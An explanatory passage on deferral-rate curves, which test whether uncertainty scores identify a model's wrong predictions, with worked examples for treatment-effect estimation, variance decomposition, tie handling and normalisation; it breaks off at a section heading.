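# Deferral-rate curves: testing uncertainty estimates by withholding the most uncertain predictions

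## What the test asks and the concepts it needs

Many machine-learning models attach an uncertainty score to each prediction. A deferral-rate curve is a graph used to test whether the predictions with high scores are the ones the model gets wrong. An evaluator withholds predictions in order of uncertainty, highest first, and measures the error on those that remain. The curve plots this error against the deferral rate, which is the share of predictions withheld.

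Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, ten of them wrong, and we withhold the ten with the highest uncertainty scores. If the score is informative, six of the mistakes might be among those ten, which leaves four in 90 predictions and lowers the error rate from 10% to 4.4%. A score unrelated to the mistakes would catch about one of them, leaving nine in 90, so the error rate stays at 10% and the curve is flat. A misleading score can raise the error rate. If the model is most confident where it is wrong, all ten withheld predictions may be correct, which leaves ten mistakes in 90, or 11.1%.

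The test imitates a workflow in which a model abstains when it is likely to make a mistake and leaves the case to a human expert. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys models that can do this. Deferring saves time because the expert sees only a few cases, but it depends on those being the cases the model is likely to get wrong.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

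Suppose a clinic has records of several thousand people with migraine, nearly all of them under sixty, and wants to predict how many migraine-free days a patient will have next month on a new drug. The prediction for a woman of 85 is uncertain because the clinic has seen hardly anyone like her. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of data, so records of more patients in their eighties would reduce it. The clinic has hundreds of close matches for a man of 40, but his number of migraine-free days will still vary with sleep, stress and the weather. Those variations create aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the outcome itself and would remain even with a few hundred more matches.

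The boundary between the two kinds depends partly on what the clinic records. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that an outcome can look random because the data lack some relevant characteristic. If patients kept sleep diaries, part of the man's apparent noise would become predictable. The survey also describes errors that fit neither label well because they come from a model too simple for its task. A straight line fitted to a curved relation stays wrong in places no matter how many records the clinic collects, and a score that tracks only scarcity or noise may miss those places.

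Researchers commonly measure epistemic uncertainty by comparing the predictions of many versions of a model that all fit the data. These predictions differ more where records are scarce, so their variance can serve as an uncertainty score.

### Treatment effects and the missing outcome

The patient's own question is usually whether the drug would help, and that is harder to predict than how she will fare on it. In the standard framework, which Jesson, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models*, follow, each person has two potential outcomes: $Y^1$, the outcome with treatment, and $Y^0$, the outcome without it. The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is the expected difference between them for people with characteristics $x$:

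$$\mathrm{CATE}(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y^1 - Y^0 \mid X = x] = \mu^1(x) - \mu^0(x)$$

Here $\mu^1(x)$ and $\mu^0(x)$ are the average outcomes with and without treatment. The CATE is an average, so noise in a single person's outcome is not an error in the estimate. Jesson and colleagues therefore rank people by epistemic uncertainty alone.

Nobody observes both potential outcomes for the same patient at the same time. Suppose a patient takes the drug this month and has 24 good days. If she would have had 20 without it, the effect is four days, but nobody can observe that second number. Stopping the drug next month would not reveal it, because other conditions may have changed by then. A randomised trial gives a sound average effect for a group, but it does not show the effect on each participant, who is still in only one arm.

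To draw a deferral-rate curve, the evaluator has to know how wrong each prediction was. This is possible when a model reads handwritten digits, because someone can look up the right answer, but no patient record contains the true effect of a treatment. Researchers therefore usually run the test on semi-synthetic data, in which they keep the characteristics of real people and use a formula of their own to simulate each person's outcomes with and without treatment. One common dataset takes its characteristics from the Infant Health and Development Program. Simulating both outcomes makes the true effect known for everyone, but a curve that looks good under the researchers' formula may not look good in a clinic.

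With true effects in hand, the usual measure of error is the root PEHE, short for precision in estimation of heterogeneous effects. Despite the word "precision", lower is better. It is the root mean squared gap between estimated and true CATEs:

$$\sqrt{\epsilon_{\mathrm{PEHE}}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\widehat{\mathrm{CATE}}(x_i) - \mathrm{CATE}(x_i)\right)^2}$$

In the migraine example, the error in the estimated effect is measured in days. Jesson and colleagues also count how often the model recommends the wrong treatment, given a rule that it recommends the drug if the estimated effect is positive. The two measures can rank predictions differently. Suppose the drug would give one patient eight extra good days and the model estimates two. The estimate is six days off, but the model still correctly recommends the drug. Suppose another patient would have half a good day fewer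 on the drug and the model estimates a gain of half a day. The model then wrongly recommends the drug, although its estimate is off by only one day.

Estimating a CATE from ordinary medical records takes two further assumptions, and they fail in different ways.

The first is that there is no hidden confounding, meaning no unmeasured factor that influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare. The average outcome among treated people with characteristics $x$ can stand in for $\mu^1(x)$ only if this holds, and likewise for the untreated. If neurologists give the drug mainly to the most severely affected patients, and the records leave out severity, treated patients will have fewer good days than untreated ones and the drug will look useless or harmful. Adding more records of the same sort doesn't correct this error, and many versions of a model trained on them can agree closely on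 the wrong answer.

Overlap is the other assumption. It concerns the propensity score, which is the probability of treatment given a person's characteristics, $p(t=1 \mid x)$. Overlap holds if, for some $\eta$ between 0 and 0.5, everyone's score satisfies

$$\eta < p(t=1 \mid x) < 1 - \eta$$

so that people of every description could have turned up in either group. If doctors never prescribe the drug to patients with heart disease, the records hold nothing from which to estimate $\mu^1$ for such patients. Jesson and colleagues treat this as one more case of missing data. Versions of the model will disagree about the treated outcome of a heart patient, and the epistemic uncertainty of the CATE will be high. A failure of overlap can thus show up in the score, whereas hidden confounding can leave no trace in it.

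The older remedy is to drop people whose propensity score is close to 0 or 1. For a CATE, dropping people means withholding a recommendation, so the propensity score is a competing way to decide whom to defer. But it ignores how many similar people the records contain. A group of 20,000 with a propensity of 5% has about a thousand treated patients to learn from, while a group of ten with a propensity of 50% has five.

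### One curve under several names

C. K. Chow introduced the reject option, which lets a system decline to answer, in 1957. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave an optimum rule for rejecting cases and a general relation between the rejection rate and the error rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) presents the rule in modern notation, with a penalty for each kind of mistake and another for rejection. The system abstains when the expected penalty for its best answer exceeds the penalty for rejecting. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0.2 for a rejection, the system should abstain whenever its most probable answer has a probability below 80%.

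Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities are exactly right, and the error rate is then bound to fall as rejections increase. But *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option* (Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar, 2009) points out that real models only estimate these probabilities, often with considerable error. The curve shows whether the error rate still falls when the probabilities are estimated. It also doesn't require setting a penalty for rejections, which Franc and colleagues note can be hard when the penalties for mistakes and rejections are in different units.

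Engineers were drawing such curves well before they had a settled name. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Geist and Wilkinson (1992) plotted them for systems that read hand-printed digits, in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*. More than 25 organisations had submitted answers with confidence scores, and these scores determined the order in which answers were rejected. Geist and Wilkinson explained that where the curve is flat, the system is rejecting answers at random.

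Geist also classified 10,000 of the digits himself and marked 1.22% of them as ambiguous. His error rate on the rest was 0.35%, less than a quarter of the best machine's at the same deferral rate. With nothing withheld, both had error rates of about 1.6%, but the scoring counted every digit he marked as ambiguous as an error until he withheld it, which makes the machine look better by comparison. One competing team exploited the same scoring rule. For 90% of the images its system withheld, the team had deliberately submitted an illegal character, which raised the error at the start of the curve and made the drop look steeper.

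Nadeem and colleagues named the accuracy-rejection curve and defined it as accuracy plotted against the rejection rate, from 0 to 1. They wanted to choose between methods for diagnosing disease from microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, and argued that leaving a doubtful sample unclassified is safer in medicine. They found that the curves of two methods can cross. In one experiment on synthetic data, a support vector machine was more accurate than a random forest, by about 87% to 85%, when both had to classify every sample, but the random forest was more accurate when each method deferred half of the samples. Comparing models on all their predictions can therefore lead to choosing the wrong one when some cases will go to a human.

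A more theoretical line of work studies deferral under the name "selective classification". El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define coverage as the share of cases a classifier accepts and risk as its average loss on those cases, and call the relation between them the risk-coverage trade-off. They study problems without noise, where at least one of the rules the classifier can choose from is always correct. In that setting, a classifier can guarantee zero error on the cases it accepts by withholding every case on which the rules that fit the training data disagree. If the set of rules is finite, the withheld share shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. If the set is infinite, as with all linear classifiers, an unlucky distribution of cases can force the classifier to withhold everything. Many epistemic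 scores also measure disagreement among models that fit the data, but real problems are noisy, so the guarantee does not carry over.

The risk-coverage curve is now the standard in classification. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) calls the area under this curve the leading metric for classifiers that can abstain.

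In computer vision, the same graph is called a "sparsification plot". Ilg, Çiçek and colleagues (2018) used it in *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow* for networks that estimate how each pixel moves from one video frame to the next. They removed the pixels with the highest estimated uncertainty and averaged the endpoint error (the distance between estimated and true motion) over the rest. For one of their networks, removing 20% of the pixels halved the average error.

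Jesson and colleagues applied the test to treatment effects, where they knew of no earlier comparison of rejection methods. They used the term "rejection rate", but in their setting a withheld recommendation leaves the decision to a human expert, hence the word "deferral".

| Name | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | With an informative score, from left to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-rejection curve | Share withheld | Accuracy on the retained set | Rises |
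| Risk-coverage curve | Share retained ("coverage") | Average loss on the retained set | Rises |
| Sparsification plot | Share of pixels removed | Average endpoint error on the remaining pixels | Falls |
| Deferral-rate curve for treatment effects | Share withheld | Root PEHE or recommendation error rate on the retained set | Falls |

The axes vary even under a single name. El-Yaniv and Wiener's own diagram has risk along the bottom and coverage up the side.

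"Coverage" can mean the share of cases a model answers, but statisticians also use it for the share of cases in which a stated uncertainty interval contains the true value. A model that answers 80% of cases and gives intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time has a coverage of 80% in the first sense and 95% in the second. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* is about models that abstain, but the coverage in its title is that of the prediction sets. Calling the share of cases answered "retained share" and the share of intervals that contain the true value "interval coverage" avoids the confusion.

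## The uncertainty score that decides what is withheld

To draw a deferral-rate curve for treatment effects, the evaluator needs one number per person to rank by. Jesson and colleagues get this number by splitting the variance of a person's effect, $Y^1 - Y^0$, into noise in the outcomes and uncertainty about which model is right.

### Splitting the variance of an effect

Suppose the migraine clinic has a large collection of models that all fit its records. Each model $\omega$ predicts an average outcome with the drug, $\mu^1_\omega(x)$, and without it, $\mu^0_\omega(x)$. Its estimate of the effect is the difference, $d_\omega(x) = \mu^1_\omega(x) - \mu^0_\omega(x)$. If $\bar d(x)$ is the average of these estimates over all the models, a patient's own effect differs from it by

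$$Y^1 - Y^0 - \bar d(x) = \left[Y^1 - Y^0 - d_\omega(x)\right] + \left[d_\omega(x) - \bar d(x)\right]$$

The bracket with the outcomes in it holds the noise around one model's estimate, and the other holds that model's distance from the average. To get the variance, we square both sides and average over outcomes and models. The product of the two brackets drops out, because under any given model the noise averages to zero. What remains is the law of total variance:

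$$\mathrm{Var}[Y^1 - Y^0 \mid x] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\omega\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y^1 - Y^0 \mid x, \omega)\right]}_{\text{expected outcome noise}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\omega\left[\mu^1_\omega(x) - \mu^0_\omega(x)\right]}_{\text{disagreement about the effect}}$$

The noise term is aleatoric. The disagreement term is epistemic, and it alone serves as the uncertainty score.

The noise term would be hard to estimate anyway. It depends on whether a patient who has a lucky month on the drug would also have had a lucky month without it, and nobody observes both months. If the noise in each outcome has a variance of 9, the noise in the effect can have a variance between 0 and 36, depending on how the noise in the two outcomes is correlated.

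### Estimating the disagreement

The clinic cannot average over every plausible model, but it can draw $M$ of them and use the spread of their estimates:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(d_m(x) - \bar d(x)\right)^2, \qquad \bar d(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} d_m(x)$$

If four models estimate that the drug adds two, three, five and six good days, the average is four and the score is (4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5. Dividing by $M$ makes the score slightly too small on average. Dividing by $M-1$ would correct this, but it would not change the ranking because it multiplies everyone's score by the same factor.

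The random error from using few models affects the ranking. If the models' estimates are roughly normally distributed, the standard error of a score from $M$ models is $\sqrt{2/(M-1)}$ times the true variance. That is 71% of the true variance with five models and 14% with a hundred, so scores from five models will often rank two patients in the wrong order.

For a single yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a scan shows disease, Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling*, estimate the epistemic part as the variance of the models' probabilities $p_m$ and the aleatoric part as the average of $p_m(1-p_m)$. The two always add up to $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, so the total depends only on the average probability $\bar p$. For example, the total is 0.25 whether two models both give 0.5 or one gives 0 and the other gives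 1, but it is all noise in the first case and all disagreement between the models in the second.

Jesson and colleagues draw the models using dropout, one of several methods researchers use. Dropout switches off a random subset of a neural network's units at each training step. They leave it on at test time and run each patient's data through the network many times. Each run uses a different subset of units, so it counts as a different model. With a penalty on large weights and a tuned dropout rate, this approximates drawing from the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over models given the data.

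An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately, usually on the same data but from different random starting weights. Each network supplies one draw, so five draws require five rounds of training. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tests an ensemble of five TARNets. A TARNet is a network whose shared early layers branch into one output for treated patients and another for untreated ones.

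DUE uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the predictions for any set of inputs are jointly normal. With a suitable measure of similarity, its uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. In DUE, a neural network condenses a patient's characteristics into features, and the Gaussian process makes predictions from those features. Treatment is one more input, coded 0 or 1. The evaluator enters the same patient with both codes and draws pairs of outcomes from the joint distribution. DUE had lower errors after deferral than the dropout networks it was compared with.

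### Why both outcomes must come from the same draw

The variance of a difference depends on how the two quantities move together:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mu^1 - \mu^0) = \mathrm{Var}(\mu^1) + \mathrm{Var}(\mu^0) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\mu^1, \mu^0)$$

Suppose one model predicts that a patient will have 10 good days without the drug and 14 with it, and another predicts 14 without it and 18 with it. The models differ by four days on each outcome, but both estimate that the drug adds four good days.

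If a patient's two predicted outcomes each have a variance of 0.5 and their covariance is 0.4, the variance of the effect is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. An evaluator who ignored the covariance and added the two variances would get 1.0, five times the correct value. This error can also reverse the ranking of patients. If a second patient's predicted outcomes each have a variance of 0.3 and no covariance, his correct score is 0.6, so the clinic should withhold his recommendation before the first patient's. Ignoring the covariance would reverse that order, because the first patient would score 1.0 and the second would still score 0.6.

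To keep the covariance, the evaluator subtracts one predicted outcome from the other within each draw, then takes the variance of the differences across draws. With an ensemble, both outcomes must come from the same network. With dropout, any layers the two predictions share must have the same units switched off for both. Switching off a new random set of units for each prediction would lose some or all of the covariance without causing any visible error.

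Separate models for treated and untreated patients are the exception. Jesson and colleagues include a "T-learner", which fits one network to the treated patients and another to the untreated. The covariance is zero, and adding the variances is correct, if the networks share no parameters, no prior assumption links them, and the evaluator draws from each independently. But the zero comes from the models' design. Severity still affects both outcomes in real patients, and separate networks cannot use that link, so their score may be 1.0 where a shared network's would be 0.2.

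Where overlap fails, the variance of the effect stays high even if the covariance between the two predicted outcomes is large. Suppose heart patients never get the drug, and their predicted outcome has a variance of 1.0 with it and 0.01 without it. The covariance cannot exceed the product of the standard deviations, which is 0.1 here, so the variance of the effect is at least 1.01 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.81.

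The score is less reliable for the clinic's 85-year-old patient. Both of her predicted outcomes have high variance, but if the model assumes that the drug adds about the same number of days at every age, most of that uncertainty will cancel in the difference between them. Her score will then be low because of an assumption the clinic can hardly test, since it has so few records of patients her age.

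### Matching the score to the error

Whether to rank by epistemic or total uncertainty depends on what the evaluator counts as an error. Suppose a model predicts $\hat y(x)$ good days on the drug, and the true average for such patients is $\mu(x)$. Measured against the number of days a patient actually has, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - \hat y(x))^2 \mid x\right] = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x) + \left(\mu(x) - \hat y(x)\right)^2$$

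The last term is the regret, the part of the error that someone who knew the true average would avoid. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) proves that the epistemic variance is the best available estimate of the regret under squared loss. If the prediction is the average over plausible models, $\bar\mu(x)$, and model $\omega$ is the true one, the regret is $(\mu_\omega(x) - \bar\mu(x))^2$. Averaging this over the models gives the variance of their predicted means, which is the epistemic variance.

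Suppose the clinic's 40-year-old patient has a noise variance of 9 and an epistemic variance of 0.2, while the 85-year-old woman has a noise variance of 4 and an epistemic variance of 3. If we score predictions against next month's diary, the expected squared errors are 9.2 for him and 7 for her, so we should withhold his prediction first. If we score them against the true average for similar patients, the expected squared errors are 0.2 and 3, so we should withhold hers first.

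Root PEHE measures error against true averages, so the epistemic score is the right one to use with it. An evaluator who instead simulated two noisy outcomes per person and scored the model against their difference would need the total uncertainty score.

The recommendation error rate needs a different score again, because it counts only whether the model gets the sign of the effect wrong. Suppose the models' estimates average eight extra days for one patient, with a standard deviation of three, and half a day for a second patient, with a standard deviation of one. Ranking by variance withholds the first patient's recommendation before the second's, because her variance is 9 and the second patient's is 1. But if the estimates are normally distributed, the chance that the recommendation is wrong is about 0.4% for the first patient and 31% for the second. Jesson and colleagues rank by variance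 for both measures. A closer match for the recommendation error rate would be the share of sampled models whose estimated effect has the opposite sign to the average. Scores based on intervals can also take the sign into account, including intervals that widen to allow for hidden confounding.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) make the same point about classification in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*. They derive a family of uncertainty measures from different losses and show, in theory and in experiments, that deferral works best when the measure comes from the loss used to score the predictions. Their epistemic measure for right-or-wrong scoring is zero whenever all the sampled models favour the same class, however much their probabilities differ.

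### How much the choice matters

Franc and Paplham tested the two scores on simulated data. In each trial they drew a random cubic polynomial as the true function, with a variance of 1 for the intercept and 0.1 for each of the other coefficients. They drew inputs $x$ from a standard normal distribution and added noise with a variance of $0.1 + 0.04(x+8)^2$, which rises with $x$ over the sampled range. They compared ranking predictions by total uncertainty, by epistemic uncertainty, and by noise alone with the polynomial fitted by maximum likelihood. They repeated this for a range of training-set sizes and averaged the results over 3,000 trials.

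To score the rankings, they plotted a regret-coverage curve, which is a risk-coverage curve with regret as the error. The area under it, which they call AuReC, is smaller for a better ranking. The epistemic score had the smallest area at every training-set size. The total score did almost as well as the epistemic score with little data, but its results converged on those of ranking by noise alone as the data grew.

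Before any data arrive, the epistemic variance is $1 + 0.1(x^2 + x^4 + x^6)$, which is 1 at the centre and 9.4 at both $x=-2$ and $x=2$. The noise variance at those ends is only 1.5 and 4.1. The total variance is therefore 10.9 and 13.5 at the ends, against 3.7 at the centre, so predictions at the ends are withheld first under both scores. With more data, the epistemic variance shrinks. Because a cubic has four coefficients, the epistemic variance averages roughly four times the noise variance divided by the number of records, or about 0.001 with 10,000 records. The noise variance still differs by 2.6 between the ends, so it determines the order under the total score. Predictions on the right, where outcomes are noisy, are then withheld, while those on the far left are kept even though the fitted curve is also poor there.

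This experiment favors the epistemic score because the models include the true function and the noise level is known. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) compares the two tasks on real images that many people have labelled. One dataset has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 images. If 45 of 50 people call an image a cat, the other five labels indicate how much of a classifier's error on that image is unavoidable, and the rest of the error is regret.

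Fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty were ranked by how much they reduced total error and by how much they reduced regret. On the dataset with fifty labels per image, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.96. Most images with high total error also had high regret, so a score that identified the first group largely identified the second. The rankings diverged when the classifiers improved. On a group of eight smaller datasets, training on the full spread of labels instead of one label per image cut regret's median share of the error from 59% to 37%. The correlation between the rankings then fell to 0.25 on one set of tree images. This fits the polynomial experiment, in which the choice of score also mattered more as the model learned more.

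Paplhám and colleagues also prove that if the evaluator limits both total error and regret on the retained set, the best score is a weighted sum of the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties, with at least half the weight on the epistemic part. Equal weights give the same ranking as total uncertainty.

### Whether the two kinds can be separated

These results depend on measuring the two kinds of uncertainty separately, and several recent papers dispute that this is possible. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, a paper about language-model agents, point out that researchers do not agree on definitions. Suppose only two models fit the data, and one gives an outcome a probability of 0 while the other gives it 1. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models that still fit the data.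 A deferral score based on variance uses the first definition, because it measures disagreement.

Their empirical objection is stronger. They cite experiments by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh in which estimates of the two kinds had rank correlations of between 0.8 and 0.999 across many methods. At the top of that range, both estimates rank predictions in almost the same order. Paplhám and colleagues reply that a high correlation need not mean the estimates are bad, because the true quantities can be correlated too. On the images with fifty labels each, the true quantities had a correlation of 0.87. But they also found that current methods gained little from using two estimates. On the two datasets where total error and regret clearly differed, the best weighted sum of the estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the optimum than the best single estimate.

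Part of the problem is that a finite number of sampled models cannot produce every combination of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows this for classifiers whose uncertainty is measured by entropy, a common alternative to variance. When all the models are very confident, the aleatoric estimate has to exceed the epistemic one, regardless of the true epistemic uncertainty. In the paper's experiments, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% in the largest networks, and sampling more models raised it.

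The variance formulas for yes-or-no outcomes behave similarly. If four models give a probability of 0 and a fifth gives 0.1, the noise estimate is 0.018 and the disagreement is 0.0016. For an outcome such as the number of good days, a model can predict the average and the noise separately, so this constraint doesn't apply.

Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty seems to work better when the aleatoric estimate has its own source of data. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that the variance of an ensemble tracked prediction errors, while a separately learned aleatoric score tracked disagreement between people. Khalin and colleagues train one ensemble on the correct answers to medical questions and images, and fine-tune a second on the votes of several experts. They add the epistemic part from the first to the aleatoric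 part from the second, and rank cases by the sum. On four tasks, this improved their uncertainty estimates by 7% to 50% over the next-best method. A clinic cannot collect similar data for treatment effects, because it observes each patient's month only once.

The score for a CATE uses only the disagreement term, so it doesn't require a good estimate of the noise, but the disagreement must be large where the CATE estimate is wrong. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) show how this can fail in *Position*, a different paper with the same short title. They trained an ensemble of ten networks on a curve that oscillates quickly with almost no noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. On the left, all ten networks smoothed over the oscillations in much the same way. Their predictions were wrong but close together, so the epistemic estimate was low and the error was attributed to noise.

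The ensemble also missed a second source of uncertainty. Its networks differed only in their random starting weights, so their spread did not show how much the predictions would change with a different set of records. To measure this, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 new datasets and trained ten networks on each. The predictions varied more than the ensemble's spread had indicated. The other methods they tested, including ensembles trained on resampled data, also gave estimates that were too low.

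Underestimating uncertainty does not change the ranking if every patient's score shrinks by the same factor. Errors shared across the models are worse, because they lower the scores of patients whose treatment effects are hard to learn, and the clinic would keep those patients' recommendations instead of withholding them. Jiménez and colleagues advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. Held-out records cannot reveal bias in the models' predictions of how heart patients would fare on the drug, because none of those patients took it.

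## Building the curve step by step

Once everyone in the test set has an uncertainty score and a known error, drawing the curve takes only sorting and averaging. Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, describe the procedure for engineers who predict when batteries and engines will fail. For treatment effects it runs as follows:

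1. Estimate each person's treatment effect, and record the uncertainty score and the error.
2. Sort people from most to least uncertain.
3. Average the error over everyone. This is the point at a deferral rate of 0%.
4. Withhold the most uncertain person who remains, average the error over the rest, and plot it against the share withheld so far.
5. Repeat step 4 until one person is left.

The predictions stay the same throughout, and only the group whose errors we average changes. A program can do this in one pass by starting with the least uncertain person, keeping a running total of the errors, and dividing it by the number of people counted so far.

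The average in step 4 is the selective risk. If $S_d$ is the retained set at deferral rate $d$, and $\ell_i$ is the error for person $i$, then

$$R(d) = \frac{1}{|S_d|}\sum_{i \in S_d} \ell_i$$

Franc and colleagues define the same quantity for a whole population, as the expected loss on accepted predictions divided by the probability of accepting one. Neither version can be computed at a deferral rate of 100%, because there are no accepted predictions to average over. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), which tests deferral with an image classifier, leaves the risk undefined there rather than setting it to zero.

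### An example with ten people

Suppose the migraine clinic tests its model on ten simulated patients and ranks them from the most to the least uncertain estimated effect. In that order, the squared errors of the estimates are 9, 4, 0, 4, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, and the model recommends the wrong treatment for the second and sixth patients.

| Deferral rate | Squared error of the patient just withheld | Patients retained | Mean squared error | Root PEHE (days) | Recommendation error rate |
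|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 20% |
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 1.22 | 1.11 | 22% |
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 12.5% |
| 30% | 0 | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 14% |
| 40% | 4 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 17% |
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 20% |
| 60% | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 70% | 0 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0% |
| 80% | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 90% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The mean squared error falls from 2.00 to 0 overall, but rises at 30% and again at 70%. At 20%, the eight remaining patients have a total squared error of 7. The next patient deferred has an error of zero, so the total stays at 7 while the number of patients drops to seven, and the mean rises from 0.88 to 1.00. The same happens at 70%, where a total of 1 is spread over three patients instead of four.

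In general, if $k$ people remain with an average error of $R$, withholding someone whose error is $e$ changes the average by

$$R_{\text{new}} - R = -\frac{e - R}{k-1}$$

The curve therefore falls only when the person withheld has a larger error than the current average. Each person withheld also moves the curve more as fewer remain, because the denominator is $k-1$.

A single rise is weak evidence against the score. A variance predicts the average squared error, so a very uncertain estimate can still happen to be right. Even if a patient's variance of 4 is exactly correct and her error is normally distributed around zero, her squared error will be below 1 about 38% of the time. With ten or a hundred people, even a perfectly calibrated score will usually produce a few rises. Nemani and colleagues write that the error should decrease monotonically if uncertainty is a good proxy for it, which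 is reasonable to expect with thousands of people.

### What to put on the vertical axis

Root PEHE is the square root of the mean squared error, so the two rise and fall together, and both give most weight to the largest errors. The first patient accounts for 9 of the 20 units of squared error, and withholding her cuts the mean squared error by 39% but the mean absolute error by only 22%, from 1.00 to 0.78 days. Uchal, Możejko and colleagues (2026), whose *ImmuVis* model predicts protein levels in tissue images, note that the absolute error is less sensitive to outliers. That is an advantage if the clinic worries more about many slightly bad estimates than about a few very bad ones.

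None of these measures accounts for whether an error changes the treatment. In the example, the mean squared error falls by 80% between deferral rates of 0% and 50%, but the recommendation error rate is 20% at both. The clinic would defer half its patients without making its remaining recommendations more reliable.

The recommendation error rate has the opposite defect. It counts all wrong recommendations equally, whether the patient loses half a good day a month or ten. It also depends on what counts as the wrong treatment. Jesson and colleagues compute the true effects in one of their experiments from simulated outcomes without noise, so a model that recommends the treatment with the better average outcome counts as right even for a patient who would have had an unlucky month on it.

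All of these measures leave out what happens to the people whose recommendations the model withholds. Jesson and colleagues assign a penalty of 1 to a wrong recommendation and 0 to a correct one or a deferral. Deferring everyone would then incur no penalty, so the penalties are only useful for comparing uncertainty scores at the same deferral rate.

### Ties, steps and scaling

Ties are common when a score can take only a few values. If the clinic ranked patients by how many of five networks disagreed with the average recommendation, there would be at most six different scores. Suppose the third and fourth patients in the example have the same score. At a deferral rate of 30%, the clinic defers only one of them, and the mean squared error is 1.00 if it defers the third and 0.43 if it defers the fourth.

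*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) breaks ties by the order of the cases in the data, which is safe only if that order is unrelated to the errors. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) breaks them at random and averages over 50 draws. One of its scores is a yes-or-no flag that splits 300 answers into tied groups of 221 and 79, so the order within each group is random.

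Gogulapati avoids the draws by using the expected risk. Suppose we retain all $k$ people with lower scores, whose errors add up to $E$, and $j$ of the $m$ tied people, whose errors add up to $T$. The expected risk is

$$\frac{E + jT/m}{k + j}$$

In the example this is (3 + 4/2)/(6 + 1) = 0.71.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) plots a point only where the score changes and joins the points with straight lines, which gives 0.69 in the example. It also corrects a more serious problem in earlier code, which dropped the error to zero after the last distinct score. The earlier code therefore treated the whole lowest tied group as free of error, which favoured scores that put many cases in that group. The corrected code carries the last error forward to the end of the axis.

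Large steps can hide rises in the error. If we withhold two of the ten patients at a time, the mean squared error falls from 2.00 to 0.88, 0.50, 0.25 and 0, and both rises disappear. Jesson and colleagues use steps of 5% in one experiment, Nemani and colleagues use 2%, and Uchal and colleagues use 100 equal steps. Each step should be a share of the original test set. Nemani and colleagues describe theirs both as 2% of the dataset and as 2% of the remaining cases, but removing 2% of the remaining cases 50 times would leave 36% of the dataset. Steps also need rounding when they don't give a whole number of people. With 75 people, a deferral rate of 90% leaves 7.5, so the evaluator has to retain seven or eight.

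Some researchers divide the curve by its starting error, so every curve begins at 1. In the example, the curve would then fall to 0.25 at a deferral rate of 40%. Samra, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Image Fidelity Is Not Field Fidelity*, normalise their summary number because the raw version mixes the scale of the errors with the quality of the ranking. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) likewise divides by the mean absolute error on the full test set.

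Normalising can make the worse model look better. Suppose a second model starts with a mean squared error of 1.00 and reaches 0.40 at a deferral rate of 40%. Its normalised error of 0.40 is higher than the first model's 0.25, but its actual error, also 0.40, is lower than the first model's 0.50. A clinic choosing between models should therefore compare the raw curves.

It is better to compare two uncertainty scores on the same predictions, as *Prompt-Induced Score Variance* does. The curves then start at the same point and differ only because the scores withhold different cases. This is not always possible, because some uncertainty methods also change the predictions. *To Predict or to Reject* (2023) compares several methods for estimating treatment effects in social networks, and the method it proposes already has the lowest root PEHE at a deferral rate of zero. Part of its advantage at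 higher deferral rates may come from those better predictions.

### Where the threshold comes from

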